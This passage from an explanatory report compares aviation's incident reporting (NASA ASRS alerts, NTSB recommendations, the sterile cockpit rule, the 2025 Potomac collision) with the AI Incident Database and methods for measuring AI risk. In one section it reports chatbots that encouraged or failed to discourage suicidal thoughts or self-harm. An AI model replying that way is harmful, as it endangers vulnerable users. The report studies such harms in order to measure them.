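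Since 2023, the AIID's editors have tried to get explanations from companies by tagging public statements in which a developer or deployer acknowledges an incident. Richards and colleagues found such statements for only 5.8% of the incidents added since the tagging began, and a company can acknowledge an incident without explaining what caused it.

Paeth and colleagues argue that compulsory reporting would still leave gaps, because some facts cannot be recovered and developers do not always understand their own systems. They add that uncertainty has not stopped aviation from recording its failures. The 737 MAX investigations support both points. KNKT never established whether the engineer did the installation test properly, or why the captain did not warn the first officer about the trim. The American and Ethiopian investigators disagreed about the broken sensor despite having access to much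 of the same evidence.

The remaining uncertainty is much narrower in aviation than in AI. KNKT could not explain the captain's silence, but it knew what he had said and what the aircraft was doing at the time. For a typical AI incident, outsiders may not know which version of the model was running. Compulsory reports could easily include the version, though they would not answer every question about the incident.

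### Matching reports by their wording

Software can take over some of the editors' work, such as matching a new article to the right incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this on a copy of the AIID with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. A language model turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the program ranked the incidents by how close their numbers were to the article's. The right incident was among the top three suggestions 98.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% for a traditional method based on shared words. When the program had only titles, its score fell to 77.2%.

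The program could save editors a lot of searching, but Russo and colleagues have not tested it in the AIID's daily work. They tested it only on articles about incidents already in the database, so an editor would still have to recognise a new incident.

The program compares what journalists wrote, so it cannot determine why a system failed. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss causes that the text does not describe. If two products share a hidden fault but the news stories about them use different language, the program has no basis for connecting them. The AIID already has a simpler feature that suggests similar incidents based on their text. For the 737 MAX, it lists two entries on Tesla's Autopilot and one on a near miss between two self-driving cars. All of them involve automated vehicles, but an engineer worried about a system that relies on a single faulty sensor would have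 to read the articles to find out whether any are relevant.

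## Whether recorded failures lead to change, and whether risk can be measured

NASA and the NTSB can find a hazard, but they have to persuade others to remove it, most often the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer. NASA does not run airports or build aircraft, and the NTSB can only recommend changes.

### From pilots' reports to a rule

If an ASRS report describes a correctable hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing chart, NASA's analysts send an alert to the people in charge of it. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts since 1976. It issued 36 in February 2026, including 13 about airports and 8 about air traffic control. According to NASA ASRS's *Program Outputs*, the system has no operational authority, so the recipients decide what to do.

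Many recipients of NASA's alerts don't reply. NASA ASRS (2016) counted 2,212 alerts from 2006 to 2015 and 939 responses, a rate of 42%. In an earlier breakdown by NASA ASRS (2013), 27% of responses came from recipients who had acted because of the alert, and another 11% from recipients who had started to. In 19%, the recipient disputed the facts, unsurprisingly, since NASA passes on one person's account without investigating it. If these shares held for the whole decade, NASA could confirm that about one alert in nine had led to completed action. The true figure may be higher, because some recipients may have fixed the problem without replying.

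The NTSB bases its recommendations on investigations and tracks the responses. It classifies each response as acceptable or unacceptable and keeps the recommendation open until it is satisfied or decides that the recipient will not comply. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* counts more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967 across all forms of transport. In 2025 the NTSB issued 131, closed 67 as acceptable and closed 9 as unacceptable. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* counts 1,752 aviation recommendations since 2000, of which 1,396 went to the FAA.

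The FAA's "sterile cockpit" rule is a well-documented case of incident reports and accident investigations together leading to a change. The FAA had tried to persuade airlines to keep distractions out of the cockpit voluntarily. Its *Elimination of Duties and Activities of Flight Crewmembers* (1981) explains why the agency gave up on persuasion. The FAA had reviewed 475 ASRS examples of distraction from July 1976 to March 1980, and it also cited NTSB investigations of a crash at Charlotte and a mid-air collision near San Diego. The NTSB did not think the pilots' chatter had caused the San Diego collision, but thought it showed how dangerous such chatter could be.

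The accident reports showed the FAA how dangerous a distracted crew could be. The ASRS reports, many from flights that landed safely, showed that crews were still getting distracted despite the voluntary effort. In August 1980, the FAA proposed a ban on non-essential tasks and conversation, and received 18 comments. Some objected that a ban lasting until the aircraft reached cruising height would not work on short flights, so the FAA limited it to taxiing, take-off, landing and other flying below 10,000 feet, except cruise. The rule has applied to airline and air taxi crews since May 1981.

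Pilots did not always obey the sterile cockpit rule. In *The Sterile Cockpit*, Sumwalt (1993) reviewed 63 ASRS reports that analysts had labelled as relevant to the rule. Nearly half involved an aircraft straying from its assigned altitude, and the most common distraction was conversation between the pilots. He thought most of the violations were unintentional. Because he looked only at reports related to the rule, his review can't show whether distraction had become less common since 1981. It gave airlines practical ideas, such as a light to signal when cabin crew should stay out of the cockpit.

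### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter collided with American Airlines Flight 5342 half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was following a route along the Potomac River that crossed beneath the approach to one of the runways. Even a helicopter that kept to the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet could pass within about 75 feet of a landing airliner.

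The FAA had plenty of warning. FlightGlobal reported that the NTSB had found 15,214 "close-proximity events" near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. In each, a helicopter and a commercial aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Not all were near collisions, but some aircraft came much closer. NTSB chairwoman Homendy told Congress in her testimony, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, that helicopters on two routes came within 500 feet of airliners an average of 5.6 times a month.

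An automated FAA system for detecting close encounters flagged 874 events around the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the events as a near mid-air collision. Pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters through one voluntary programme alone.

Controllers at the airport had also identified the danger. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or eliminating that section of the helicopter route, but the FAA did not do so. The group then asked the FAA to mark the danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used the term "hotspots" only for hazards on the ground.

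Helicopter pilots often did not know there was a problem. The FAA had no established process for telling helicopter operators when their aircraft had triggered a collision alarm in an airliner. According to Homendy, one operator changed its procedures when it learned that it had triggered an alarm. The Army did not request the FAA's data, and its pilots hardly used its reporting systems.

In January 2026 the NTSB adopted 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the NTSB criticised the FAA for failing to analyse the available data sufficiently or act on the controllers' recommendations. One of its proposed remedies is another database, a public record of close encounters with a standard definition of "close". The FAA had already removed the dangerous stretch of the route from its charts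 in March 2025. In July 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026) was still pressing for all 50 recommendations to be put into practice.

Before Flight 514, the FAA had likewise known for years that pilots misunderstood "cleared for the approach". The 2025 collision is a harder case for McGregor's argument, because by then aviation had the shared records it lacked in 1974. Better access to those records would have helped the Army and the other helicopter operators, but the FAA had the data, and its own controllers had told it what to change.

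### The 81-fold fall in deaths

One accident cannot show whether aviation's records work. McGregor relied on a long-term trend, the 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970, and cited a post on a personal blog for it. *Aviation safety evolution (2019 update)* (Javier, 2020) divided worldwide airline deaths, averaged over five years, by the distance passengers flew. The result fell from 3,218 deaths per trillion passenger-kilometres in 1970 to 40 in 2019.

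The size of the improvement depends heavily on the measure. In the same post, Javier calculated that fatal accidents per million flights fell about 12-fold, from 6.35 to 0.51. Aircraft now carry more people over longer distances, so each safe flight adds more passenger-kilometres than it did in 1970. MIT professor Arnold Barnett prefers to count deaths per boarding, because this gives a passenger's chance of dying on a flight. By that measure, the risk fell about 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

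Flying has become far safer by any of these measures, but the reasons are less clear. Barnett suggests a combination of technology such as collision avoidance systems, extensive training, and the work of the FAA and the NTSB. He acknowledged in MIT News' *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever* that his earlier paper on the trend did not explain its causes, and he has not tried to separate their effects. Doing so would be difficult, since NASA traces airliners' collision avoidance system partly to the ASRS.

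Barnett's figures also suggest that access to past investigations is not enough to make flying safe. In 2018–2022, passengers in the countries with the worst safety records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest countries. Airlines in the worst group can also read the NTSB's published reports. The difference presumably depends more on whether airlines and regulators have the money, staff and authority to apply the lessons.

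The 81-fold fall is consistent with McGregor's argument, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from keeping records. NASA says the number of accidents the ASRS has prevented is "unknowable". The sterile cockpit rule is better evidence that records can cause a change, because the FAA explained which reports had persuaded it, though nobody knows how many crashes the rule has prevented.

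### Who uses the AI Incident Database

McGregor designed the AIID for four kinds of user, and gave an example of how each might benefit:

- A product manager planning a video recommender for children would find that YouTube Kids had recommended inappropriate videos, and would add requirements to prevent this.
- A risk officer at a social network would find the "good morning" mistranslation before launching a translation feature, and could make sure that the network labelled its translations as machine-made.
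- An engineer working on a self-driving car would read about a woman in China whom a system shamed for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus. The engineer would then test the car on similar images.
- A researcher would study how the rate of a type of incident, such as those involving policing, changed over time.

The best evidence of the database's use is in research. Both studies of company filings drew on it, as did Mengesha and colleagues. It has also influenced policy. In his June 2026 review, McGregor wrote that the OECD built its common framework for reporting AI incidents on foundations the AIID had helped to lay, and that the framework had prompted work on incident standards at ETSI, a European standards body, and ISO, its international counterpart. The Guardian used the AIID's analysis in reporting that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale".

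There is less evidence that risk officers routinely use the database. Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 people who work on AI risk and safety. They described relying on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches, and compliance teams in financial firms were sharing news links informally. This closely resembles the lists of links that McGregor had set out to replace. In a related survey, however, 42 of 44 respondents said they would use a dashboard of incident trends if they could trust it.

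McGregor also writes that the AIID's work has enabled thousands of researchers, educators and engineers to build better and safer systems, but he does not name any product that a company changed because of an entry. Such changes may well have happened without the database's editors hearing about them. An engineer who reads about an incident and adds a test has no particular reason to tell the editors, and the company's lawyers might prefer to keep the change private. NASA and the NTSB can more easily find out what changed, because they send their warnings to specific organisations and record the replies. The AIID's editors do not issue recommendations, so they have no replies to track.

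McGregor considers the database's achievements real but "far from enough". He wanted companies and governments to build a network of shared records, but it "has not materialized in the way we hoped". He thinks the effort is probably stuck unless companies' lawyers and engineers work together more closely.

### Measuring whether AI is getting safer

McGregor's example of a researcher tracking policing incidents raises a separate problem. The number of incidents in a database can rise for three reasons: people use AI more, each use becomes more likely to cause harm, or contributors find and report a larger share of the harm. Roughly,

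recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm recorded.

Only the second factor indicates whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use. Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating this factor by dividing total harm by exposure, the amount of use during which the harm could occur. They then compare the results for two periods.

The main example concerns people in the US who talk to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them, even if no injury follows.

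Incident databases are a poor guide to how often harmful AI conversations occur. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and found 2 matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations described in those incidents rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two of the 2025 entries covered very large groups of cases. The OECD's monitor had 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but only 1 and 3 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

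They therefore built their main estimates from other sources:

1. They estimated how many people in the US used any chatbot each week, based on ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic to such services and the share of its users who are American. The total rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these people had a conversation about suicide or self-harm each week, based on the share that OpenAI had announced for its own users. This gave the exposure.
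3. They multiplied the conversations by the share of replies that OpenAI judged undesirable in its own tests. They put this at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
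| Harmful share | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.55 times |

The number of harmful conversations rose by about 1.6 million, while the risk in each conversation fell by nearly half. Mengesha and colleagues print the final division upside down, as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3, but their answer of about 0.55 is right. They call this pattern "mitigating" because more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful. They would have called it "escalating" if exposure and the risk per use had both risen.

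The estimate depends on large assumptions. The researchers applied OpenAI's 0.15% to both years and to every other company's chatbots, and assumed those chatbots improved at the same rate as ChatGPT. They also did not distinguish teenagers from adults, although many of the best-known cases involve teenagers, who are heavy users of role-playing services such as Character.AI. OpenAI ran its tests on deliberately challenging conversations, so the share of bad replies in ordinary ones may have been lower.

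The fall in risk also restates figures that went into the calculation. The 0.60 for 2024 is OpenAI's 60%, and the 0.33 for 2025 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by the number of conversations in each period. The calculation shows that use grew faster than the replies improved, but it is not an independent check on whether they improved.

Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then ran a simulation with random errors of about that size. It gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "escalating" 9.8% and "unclassifiable" 31.6%. These weights depend on the researchers' rough guesses about the errors. The simulation also treated errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers had calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would affect both and largely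 cancel out in the risk per conversation, so the simulation probably overstates the uncertainty about that risk, at least if OpenAI's percentages are right.

Aviation's voluntary reports have a similar limitation. NASA ASRS's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) warns that the several thousand reports NASA receives each year of aircraft straying from their altitude could cover more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. The reports show only the minimum number of events, and NASA considers the explanations in them more valuable than the totals. Javier and Barnett could calculate death rates only because fatal airline crashes are hard to miss and other organisations count flights, passengers and distances.

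Self-driving cars come closest to this among the AI systems that Mengesha and colleagues examined. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and the researchers counted 537 reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated from industry figures that the cars' total mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate of reported crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%, much higher than for chatbots, mainly because the crash counts came from compulsory reports.

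The researchers could not classify the trend for deepfake scams or for AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, because attackers do not disclose how often they try or whether they used AI, and victims rarely report failed attempts. In one set of industry data, confirmed breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall at large firms probably reflects changes in which organisations supplied data that year. They could classify the trend for voice-cloning fraud only by counting everyone whom criminals might target, because nobody knows how many people the criminals called.
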